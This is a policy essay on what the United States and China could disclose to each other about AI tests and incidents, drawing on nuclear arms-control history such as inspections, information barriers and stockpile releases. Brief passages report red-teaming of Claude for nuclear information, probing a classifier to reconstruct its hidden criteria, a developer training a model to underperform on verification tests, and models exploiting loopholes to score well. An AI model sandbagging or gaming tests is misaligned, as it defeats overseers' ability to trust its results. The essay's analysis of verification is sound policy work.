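The left side is what a cheat risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. W is what the cheat can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it can expect if the agreement collapses first, and k is the cost of the attempt. δ reduces the value of anything that comes later.

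Inspections raise the detection rate τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But if they also teach the inspecting state how to win a conflict more easily, S shrinks, because avoiding the conflict is worth less. In an invented example that leaves out δ, λ is 0.1, W − V is 50 and k is 1, so the temptation to cheat is 4. With S at 10 and a detection rate of 0.2, the left side is 2.8 and the agreement fails. Inspections that raise the detection rate to 0.8 increase the left side to 8.2, and the agreement holds. If those same inspections cut S to 4, however, the left side falls to about 3.3 and the agreement fails again. For an agreement with inspections to hold, the inspected state must also have nothing to gain from expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

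In their mathematical appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without an agreement, a state will refuse inspection to protect its advantage in a conflict, even when everyone knows it is arming. Their model therefore implies that a government's silence may be meant to protect that advantage rather than to hide that it is arming.

Before the 2003 war, for example, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Iraq obstructed these inspections even though it had no banned weapons left to hide, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

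Between the world wars, British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because their stocks had run dangerously low and they did not want France or anyone else to find out. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and ordinary spying could detect it.

The American and Soviet governments understood the trade-off from the beginning. In a 1951 report quoted by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures" by the United States.

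### A sensor at the factory gate

The same secrets that blocked the first negotiations on intermediate-range missiles did not prevent the 1987 treaty that abolished those missiles. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, suspecting that the Americans wanted to study its other weapons. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors examine American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

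When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators narrowed the access inspectors would have. The final treaty let the United States station inspectors outside one Soviet missile plant, at Votkinsk, which made a permitted missile with a part that looked much like part of a banned one. A sensor at the gate could show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would reveal enough.

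Soviet leaders changed their minds as well. Memoirs and records of the Politburo, the top Soviet committee, show that they concluded the military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would barely change the balance of power.

Engineers later developed the sensor's basic principle into the *information barrier*, which measures a secret object but shows the inspector only whether it passes. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment for plutonium from dismantled weapons. It worked in four steps:

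1. The host puts a sealed container holding the weapon part next to a radiation detector.
2. The detector records a detailed spectrum, from which an expert could learn secret facts about the part's composition and mass.
3. A computer inside a shielded box compares the measurements with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium.
4. A green or red light comes on, and the box erases the measurements.

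The host fears that the box secretly stores the spectrum, and the inspector fears that the host built it to show green whatever it measures. One remedy is to make several identical boxes, so that the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart. Both sides can also test the box on plutonium whose properties are not secret.

American scientists demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian officials at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component. The equipment worked well enough to show that secrecy law need not prevent a check, since it revealed no secrets. But the thresholds had to be unclassified, and the two governments never used the arrangement. Both lost interest once the technical work was done.

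### Sharing ideas and opening laboratories

American officials also helped the Soviet Union make its weapons safer. *Permissive action links* are locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, also described their purpose at a public symposium in December 1962. Moscow could use the principle of the lock without knowing the codes or detailed circuits of any American weapon. Washington had good reason to share it, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

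Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has studied this case and later American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports his finding that simple technologies are easier to share. Sharing a complex one requires much more trust, because engineers on both sides have to work closely together and each side risks exposing sensitive details.

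The idea came up again in consultations in October 1991, two months after a failed coup in Moscow raised questions about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. According to records published by the National Security Archive, the Americans proposed talks on preventing unauthorised launches. General John Shalikashvili said at the outset that they did not want the exchange to go deep enough to touch on state secrets. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Obukhov, promised to recommend the subject to his leaders on that understanding. This limit meant that both sides could agree to talk without first deciding which secrets to release, but also that the talks would begin with the less sensitive material.

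Showing a rival something secret does not necessarily change its position. In 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, invited Soviet experts to two laboratories working on missile defence. Nazarkin (2024), who went along as chief Soviet negotiator, describes the trip in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. Eight leading scientists saw a laser meant to destroy missiles in flight and a particle-beam project at Los Alamos. Baker had asked for nothing in return, and Nazarkin is sure that Moscow would have refused the invitation if there had been conditions. The scientists were fascinated, but the visit had no effect on the Soviet position. Nazarkin suspected that the Americans wanted to tempt his country into a ruinously expensive race. He also learned that the particle-beam project relied on a discovery from basic research that one of the visitors, Professor Teplyakov,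 had made and published years before.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists began by discussing unclassified subjects. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes a 12-member Chinese delegation's visit to Los Alamos in July 1978. The laboratory designed nuclear weapons, but it also did basic research in buildings outside its classified areas, and the visitors discussed fusion, lasers and the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. One of them, Yang Fujia, turned out to be a link to China's weapons programme, and later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to become the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur.

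Agnew went as a private citizen. He walked through the tunnels, asked for some rock samples and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse. Foreign governments estimate the size of an underground explosion from its tremors, which are affected by the surrounding rock. His hosts apparently did not mind giving an American weapons laboratory useful data about Chinese tests.

Hecker, who also once ran Los Alamos, believes that contacts like these helped China become a more responsible nuclear power. He rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. But allegations of Chinese spying ended the weapons laboratories' formal exchanges in the late 1990s. Official cooperation on securing nuclear materials has since broken down too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which helped host an unofficial meeting of American and Chinese experts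 near Beijing in July.

### The warhead data that Russia and America never exchanged

In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information about their total stocks of nuclear warheads and bomb material. The two countries had already discussed missiles and bombers, but neither had told the other how many warheads it owned, including those in storage. Both governments wanted the figures to help them check that dismantled weapons stayed dismantled.

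In 1995 American officials offered a draft of the formal agreement that the newly amended Atomic Energy Act required. Russia broke off the talks late that year, and they never resumed. American accounts usually blame resistance in the Russian security services and worsening relations, including over NATO expansion. Russia also had more to hide, since outsiders knew much less about its stocks than about America's.

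The exchange failed even though both presidents had approved it and American law allowed it, which suggests that legal permission is not the main problem. Russia lost interest during the year or so that the negotiators spent on the required agreement. A quicker procedure might have produced at least a first exchange.

### The United States publishes its total

On May 3, 2010, the United States announced that its stockpile held 5,113 nuclear warheads at the end of September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. The figure left out several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Officials had kept recent totals secret for decades. One reported worry was that someone could combine the total with published figures for plutonium to estimate how much an average warhead contained.

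The Obama administration released the number as Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty members opened a conference in New York, where it wanted credit for disarming. The information was Formerly Restricted Data, so the Energy and Defense Departments had to agree to release it, but they did not need Russia to sign anything or prove that it could keep a secret. The timing of later releases depended more on political events than on any fixed schedule.

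| Date of release | Date of the count | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | September 2009 | 5,113 |
| April 2014 | September 2013 | 4,804 |
| January 2017 | September 2016 | 4,018 |
| March 2018 | September 2017 | 3,822 |
| October 2021 | September 2020 | 3,750 |
| July 2024 | September 2023 | 3,748 |

In 2019 the first Trump administration refused a request from the Federation of American Scientists for the previous year's total, without giving a reason. The Biden administration published that figure and several others in 2021, then did not release another for nearly three years.

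Within weeks of the American release in 2010, Britain announced that it would hold no more than 225 warheads, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling and stopped publishing some of its figures. Russia and China did not publish their totals in response. The American release did no obvious harm to the country's security, but it did not start a general exchange.

### Did secrecy law stop these exchanges?

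The stockpile figures are the clearest evidence that political will mattered more than law. Officials published the number in 2010, withheld it in 2019 and published it again in 2021, as administrations and their priorities changed. The statute was the same throughout, and releasing the number was no more dangerous in 2019 than in the other years.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports the same conclusion. Soviet leaders accepted access that they had refused a few years earlier, after deciding that their generals had exaggerated the danger. Coe and Vaynman treat the trade-off between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control, but in this case the severity of the trade-off depended partly on whom the leaders believed. A government that wants an agreement will question its security services' objections more closely than one that doesn't.

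Other work on arms control emphasizes politics even more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that fears of espionage become worth addressing only once both sides are open to a deal in principle. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* examines how domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. An obvious example is Mikhail Gorbachev becoming Soviet leader in 1985.

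On the other hand, secrecy rules limited or slowed talks before leaders made any decision. Soviet rules kept Dobrynin and his colleagues so ignorant that they could hardly have recognised a good bargain, let alone suggested one to Moscow. American law added a step to the warhead talks when delay was harmful. In 1991 both delegations ruled out state secrets before discussing what might be useful. If officials never proposed an exchange because they assumed the rules forbade it, the archives would also contain little trace of it, so a history based on negotiating records probably understates the effect of law.

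Secrecy law seldom stopped an exchange that leaders on both sides wanted. It had more influence on the form of the exchange and how long it took. It favoured giving a single total rather than a detailed list, and showing a green light for a passed test rather than the measured spectrum. Those forms protected real secrets, and negotiators might have insisted on many of them even if the law had not required it.

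### How far the comparison with AI holds

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off clearly applies to AI. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing might also learn a company's methods, or the work of an intelligence agency that rents space there. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying their proposed treaty would risk leaking sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could accept all their technical proposals and still decide that the treaty does not justify the risk of leaks.

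Foreign governments can find large data centres without permission, as they could battleships in the 1920s. The work inside them is more like the aircraft industry of that period. Governments gave up on limiting air forces partly because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) expect agreements on technologies with civilian and military uses to be hardest when outsiders cannot tell the two uses apart and the technology is widespread in the economy, because inspectors would then have to look almost everywhere.

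Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would avoid this problem because it would look quite different from civilian AI and stand apart from the wider economy. That might be true of a secret, purpose-built government programme, but it is a poor description of AI in 2026, when commercial developers openly aim at superintelligence and sell the same models to hospitals, banks and the Pentagon.

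The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles and warheads they discussed, so they could order their engineers to hand over a recording without any shareholder objecting. AI developers own most of the corresponding information, and some fear losing it to commercial rivals in the other country. Nuclear technology offers a partial precedent. The Australian company Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and the US government classified it although the work was private. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, discusses whether the company's American partner could have kept the details secret for decades, and whether Silex would have taken the technology to another country if the United States had refused to license a plant. A government negotiating about AI would face both questions with several companies at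 once.

Private ownership can also make exchanges easier, because companies regularly publish test results and accounts of incidents that a defence ministry would have kept secret. Soviet missile factories did not publish such information.

**Facts about AI go out of date quickly.** The American nuclear stockpile shrank by only about 2 per cent between 2017 and 2023, so a six-year-old figure would still have been nearly right. The SALT II data base was more than seven months old when the two leaders signed the treaty, and this caused little concern. By contrast, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would roughly triple in seven months, at the pace that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. But a government also gives away less by releasing an old AI score than by releasing an old warhead design, which may stay dangerous for generations. The best time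 to release a fact about AI may be a few months after it was sensitive, if officials can work that fast.

The sensor at Votkinsk worked because every missile had to leave through a gate and could be in only one place. But a developer can copy a model's weights onto other machines and run them in another country, so counting models at a declared site gives inspectors little information about how many copies exist elsewhere. Counting chips is closer to the old methods, because chips are physical objects that companies cannot duplicate at will.

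Copying also makes a mistaken disclosure more harmful. If a Soviet inspector learned the range of an American missile, his country would still have needed factories and years of testing to build one. A Chinese inspector who obtained the weights of an American model would have the model itself, ready to run on suitable chips. Test scores and accident descriptions do not carry this risk, so they are much closer to the missile counts and launch notices that rivals managed to exchange.

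## What could be released in declassified or summary form?

A government can release a test score in a form that reveals less than the exact figure. In the earlier example, an unreleased American model broke into 30 per cent of the simulated power-station networks in a classified test. The White House could send Beijing that figure or use one of six less revealing forms.

| Form | What Beijing might receive | What it leaves out |
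|---|---|---|
| Tear-line summary | "A new American model can break into some power-station networks." | The score, the tasks, the techniques and the agencies involved |
| Threshold statement | "The model crossed our threshold for advanced cyber capability." | The score, and perhaps the threshold |
| Score range | "It succeeded on between 20 and 40 per cent of the networks." | The exact score |
| Method without the result | A description of the simulated networks and the scoring rules | The score and any working attacks |
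| Delayed release | "30 per cent", a year later | Nothing about the score, but it is old by then |
| Technical proof | A signed message that the score was below 40 per cent | The exact score, the tasks and the model's weights |

Each form draws on a Secret report, so even a vague version needs the same declassification or foreign-disclosure approval as the score, unless the classification guide lists the fact as unclassified. The developer may also have to agree to the release, because any summary reveals that the model exists.

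### Summaries, thresholds and ranges

A *tear line* divides an intelligence report into two parts. The source and the sensitive details stay above the line, and the text below it is for readers who are not allowed to see the rest. The agency that produced the report writes both parts, so its disclosure officials can clear the lower one at the same time.

Tear lines work better for warnings than for claims about a government's own models. Suppose American intelligence learns from an informant that criminals are using an open-weight model to attack hospital software. The text below the line could name the software and the internet addresses behind the attacks without mentioning the informant. Chinese investigators could then look for those addresses in their own networks. If the summary were about an unreleased American model, they would have nothing to look for.

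A threshold statement would reveal less. IAPS, an AI policy institute, shares Hickok's reading that the NSA's director designates each covered model, so the director would presumably have to agree to any such statement. Beijing could check almost none of it, because the threshold is reportedly classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that American developers also may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria.

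De Mooy (2026) proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that governments publish the threshold and keep the tests secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under control, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, De Mooy would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, perhaps with a figure for computing power as a first screen. She accepts that computing power is a poor measure of danger. A developer can stay just below the limit, find a more efficient way to train, or add a dangerous skill afterwards through cheap extra training. But with a published threshold, Chinese officials would at least know what it meant for a model to cross it, and could apply the same standard to Chinese models.

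If a government announces only reassuring results, its silence reveals the others. If Washington told Beijing after each review that the model was below the threshold, and then said nothing about the next one, Chinese officials would infer that it had crossed the threshold. A report on a fixed schedule that covers several models avoids this, because a sentence such as "two of the nine models crossed the threshold" would not identify either of them. De Mooy wants yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

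A score range reveals more to the rival, and if the test is small, giving a range instead of the exact score may conceal nothing useful. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A published range of 20 to 40 per cent would be narrower than the evidence justified. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would shrink to about 27 to 33 per cent, and the same published range would withhold useful information about the success rate.

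Officials should fix the ranges before the test. If they chose them afterwards, they could make a score of 39 per cent look milder by reporting it as "10 to 40". Fixed ranges can still reveal scores near a boundary, though this is a smaller problem. If a slightly improved version of the model moved from "20 to 40" into "40 to 60", a reader could guess that both scores were close to 40. In either case, Beijing could check a range no more easily than an exact figure.

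### Methods and delayed results

A description of the test method can include the number of simulated networks, the tools and time the model had, whether its safeguards were off, and whether anyone defended the networks. The agency that wrote the test would have to approve the description, as would any agency or company that supplied a secret technique or owned some of the questions.

Chinese testers could do more with a method than with any of the summaries, because they could try it on their own models or on open-weight American ones and check whether it measures what it is supposed to. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* puts shared protocols among the research areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. It is more cautious about tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because these involve national security information that could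 leak to the other side.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from CAISSI and Scale AI, keeps its questions private, but outsiders can still learn a lot from its method. Scale's researchers expected models to answer more readily when a question had high benefits and low risks, and to refuse when it had low benefits and high risks. According to FedScoop, they found no such pattern. A chemist in Shanghai could write new questions of the same kind and test Chinese models for the pattern without seeing the originals.

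Delaying publication keeps a score secret only while it is new. If the government publishes the score when the developer releases the model, Chinese testers may be able to test the model themselves. If they get a similar score, they will have a reason to believe the next one the Americans publish. But an old score would be little help in a crisis over a new model.

Washington could make a delayed figure harder to falsify by publishing a *hash* of it on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. The same document always produces the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the document. The document would have to contain a long random number as well as the score, because otherwise a Chinese analyst could calculate the codes for every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. When Washington later released the score and the random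 number, Beijing could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the figure, though not that Washington had reported it honestly in the first place. An official would also have to approve publishing a code derived from a Secret document, and no public rule seems to address that.

### A tool made from nuclear secrets

Officials can also use classified knowledge in a tool without publishing that knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, did this with Anthropic. Its staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

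On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced the resulting *classifier*, a program that sorts content into categories (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) has the date). It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two organisations built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to find out what they would reveal.
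2. Using what they had learned, they wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, based on examples from the NNSA, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

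The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. With more than 300 synthetic prompts (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), they could check the classifier without sharing the classified knowledge or the conversations.

In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were weapons queries, so roughly 80 were harmless if the total was just over 300. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4 per cent. That would matter in practice because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear physics are not trying to build a weapon.

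The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic started running it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was switched on.

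Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*). Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA's testers found. But even if she is right about Claude's knowledge, the classifier may be useful, since it could identify a user who is trying to build a weapon and getting poor answers.

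The Chinese government can already read how Anthropic and the NNSA worked together, and Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Giving China the classifier itself would be riskier. Someone with unlimited queries could change a prompt one word at a time, note when the label changed and gradually reconstruct part of the NNSA's list. The NNSA would have to approve any such transfer, and the Atomic Energy Act would apply if the tool revealed Restricted Data. China also has little need for the classifier, because its own weapons designers could follow the same procedure to write a list for Chinese AI companies.

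### What a bare statement is worth

China can use a method or a procedure without trusting the United States, but a statement about a secret test is worth only as much as Beijing's confidence in whoever makes it. An invented example shows how little that may be. Suppose Washington announces that a new American model cannot break into power stations, and that Chinese analysts had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of being true. They think Washington would make the announcement 90 per cent of the time if it were true. They also think it would do so 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because a government with a new cyber weapon has good reason to deny it. Their new belief is

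(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

In 100 such cases, Washington would make 45 true announcements and 30 false ones. Since 60 per cent of its announcements would be true, hearing one would shift the analysts' estimate by only ten percentage points.

Now suppose some check makes a false announcement much harder to get away with, so Washington would make one only 10 per cent of the time. There would then be 5 false announcements alongside the 45 true ones, and the analysts' belief would rise to 90 per cent.

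In the version without a check, Washington says nothing in 25 of the 100 cases, and the model is harmless in only 5 of those. Analysts who expected an announcement and did not get one would therefore lower their belief that the model is harmless from 50 to 20 per cent. Silence would shift their belief more than an announcement would, which is a reason for Washington to think carefully before it starts issuing such statements.

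Even after a check, a rival that was very suspicious to begin with would be less convinced. If the analysts had started at 10 per cent, the unchecked announcement would raise their belief to about 14 per cent and the checked one to 50. Repeating the announcement would not help much, because the same motive to mislead would be present each time.

Several of the forms in the table could lower that 60 per cent. A published method would make a false claim easier to challenge, and a promise to release the full score later would make a false claim more likely to be exposed. The most ambitious form would let Beijing verify the claim when it is made, without seeing the evidence for it.

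### Proving a result without showing the data

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements want equipment that tests a secret model and reveals only an agreed answer, as the information barriers of the 1990s did for warhead parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies three difficulties: confirming that the testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and measuring something that matters.

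For the first two, the paper suggests a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that runs only approved code and hides the data inside it even from the machine's owner. Nvidia already offers a version on its AI chips. The power-station test might go like this:

1. The two governments inspect the test program and approve it, including the single answer it may give out, such as whether the model scored below 40 per cent.
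2. The developer loads the encrypted weights and the testers load the encrypted tasks. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the weights. Another protected processor does the same where the company runs the model for its customers, so Beijing can see whether the two models are identical.
4. The program runs the tasks. The processor then signs the answer and releases nothing else.

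American officials would have to approve the answer for release, and the 40 per cent limit would have to be unclassified, since China would see it. The developer would have to agree to load its model's weights. China might want the equipment on its own territory, but American export controls on advanced chips would probably prevent that.

Neither government has much reason to trust the processor yet. Chinese officials could suspect that an American chip contains a hidden flaw that lets its designers alter the answer. American officials would worry that Chinese specialists with physical access could extract the weights. The paper says existing chips probably could not withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with checks built into chips.

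Some proposed devices sit outside the chips, so a government could add them to existing data centres. One kind copies the data passing between chips, and another measures physical signs of activity, such as power consumption. Inspectors would compare these records with the owner's declaration and rerun a sample of the work on a small group of computers that both sides had secured. Engineers still need ways to show from the copied data that the chips did only the declared work, and to detect programs designed to fool a partial rerun.

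Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They expect that states will be able to get round the hardware checks until there is substantial progress on problems like these, but they are optimistic in the long run because they could sketch a plausible answer to every difficulty they found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that most of the methods it examined needed years of research, though engineers could design and test one type of monitoring device in under two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that suitable devices for copying data between chips still had to be designed or found.

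The checks that need the least preparation are interviewing a developer's staff and protecting employees who report violations. Both have been used in other fields, though their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. These checks also conflict most directly with secrecy law, which makes them especially hard to use here. If a Chinese interviewer asked a cleared American engineer about a score classified Secret, she would commit a crime by answering.

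Inspectors with enough physical access can sometimes do without the new technology. For example, Chinese experts could sit beside American testers and watch a model attempt agreed, unclassified tasks, though they would have to take the Americans' word that it was the right model.

Even perfect equipment would prove only that a particular model got a particular score. The developer could have trained the model to do badly on the test, or could keep a more dangerous one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying a score does not show whether a model with that score is safe.

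Rivals could develop verification equipment together before agreeing to exchange anything. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes verification as one of the most suitable subjects for joint research, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on methods for checking nuclear agreements. American and Chinese engineers could build a prototype and try to defeat it without declassifying anything if they used an open-weight model and published questions. The main danger is that one side could hide a weakness in the shared design and exploit it later.

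### Separate civilian testing

Officials would not need to declassify or summarise a fact that was never secret. CAISI could run an open test alongside the NSA's classified one, using public attack techniques and staff who had not seen the secret tasks. The score would ordinarily be unclassified from the start, and an American diplomat could quote it to Beijing once the developer agreed.

In other fields, such as car crash testing, American government researchers already share their data with the public, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In March 2026 CAISI began helping the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, evaluate AI models before agencies use them. A spokesman did not respond when asked whether the assessments would be public, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate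 AI before agency deployments*.

The first objection is that putting a test in a civilian agency does not guarantee that anybody will publish the result, as CAISSI's silence about particular models shows.

CAISI is also small, with a present budget of $10 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version, CAISI+, which it estimates would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. More money would allow more open tests, but the plan also includes high-security computing facilities and emergency assessments for the President, so some of the extra work would probably be classified.

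The more serious objection is that an open test may miss the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose the model scores 5 per cent with public techniques and 30 per cent with secret ones. A statement that it scored 5 per cent would be true but misleading, and officials could not correct the impression without hinting at the secret result. They could say the test covered only public techniques, but Chinese officials would then give the result less weight.

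Private testers work outside the government's secrecy rules. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations independently and controls the findings, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Outside testers can rarely examine an unreleased model unless the developer invites them, so their results are unlikely to replace what the government learns from early access.

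### Writing for release from the start

If the government runs a secret test under a classification guide that leaves the outcome unclassified, its staff could write a paragraph for release when they write the Secret report, while they still remember which details are sensitive.

De Mooy suggests a fixed set of outcomes for the government's reviews. A model could proceed, proceed with conditions, go to a limited group of users, wait a set time for more evidence, or face restrictions under a named law. The fixed list would prevent officials from choosing flattering words after seeing the result. She would also require unclassified summaries for Congress, and notice to an inspector general or Congress if the reviewers failed to report. She wants to make the process accountable to Americans, but Beijing could also read whatever became public.

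Agencies have a reasonable objection to writing summaries so early. Officials cannot predict what other information will become public, and a sentence that is harmless in March may, combined with later disclosures, let a reader work out something secret in September. Cautious officials would therefore write summaries too vague to be useful.

Developers could use contracts to protect their ability to publish. The confidentiality terms in Executive Order 14409, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) quotes in full, leave room for an agreement on what the parties may disclose. The agreement could state that any tests the company finished before granting access still belong to the company. It could also let either party tell any government the date and outcome of the review, and give the agency a fixed number of days to object to a planned publication.

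But a contract cannot stop an authorised official from classifying the agency's own finding. A company with a right to publish might also publish only favourable results. The government could insist that the company publish every result from an agreed set of tests, though few companies would willingly agree. A supplier that wants military work may not have the bargaining power to ask for any of this, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

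### Outside assessors and public criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) would keep the cyber benchmark classified but bring in outside experts. The NSA's director has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are laboratories that universities and other organisations run mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

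The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon. Time may be the harder constraint, since the government has a model for no more than 30 days. The assessors would also do little to reassure China directly, because their reports would be classified too and Beijing would probably regard a Pentagon contractor as part of the American defence establishment. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* separately proposes a research centre of this kind under the Commerce Department, which would at least remove the military sponsor.

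The October paper also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish the qualifications an organisation needs to become a trusted partner with early access to powerful models. An American diplomat could show these to Beijing immediately, and Chinese officials could see what kinds of organisation get such a model first and what is expected of them. Thieves could see this too, so NIST would have to weigh how precisely to describe the organisations that hold a model before its release.

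## What could the United States and China tell each other about an AI incident?

Officials can spend weeks wording a statement about a test, but they may have only hours when an AI agent has broken into a foreign network, because the other country could mistake the intrusion for an attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it would work.

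### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI after their Beijing summit in May (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The two countries discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, in exchanges that China Daily called candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American team, then told CNBC that the two sides would open a hotline for AI security incidents (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

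The leaders confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that month. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House gave much the same account, except that it called the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides would use that name. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

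Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent gave a few more details in a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and that he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary did not mention testing. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning.

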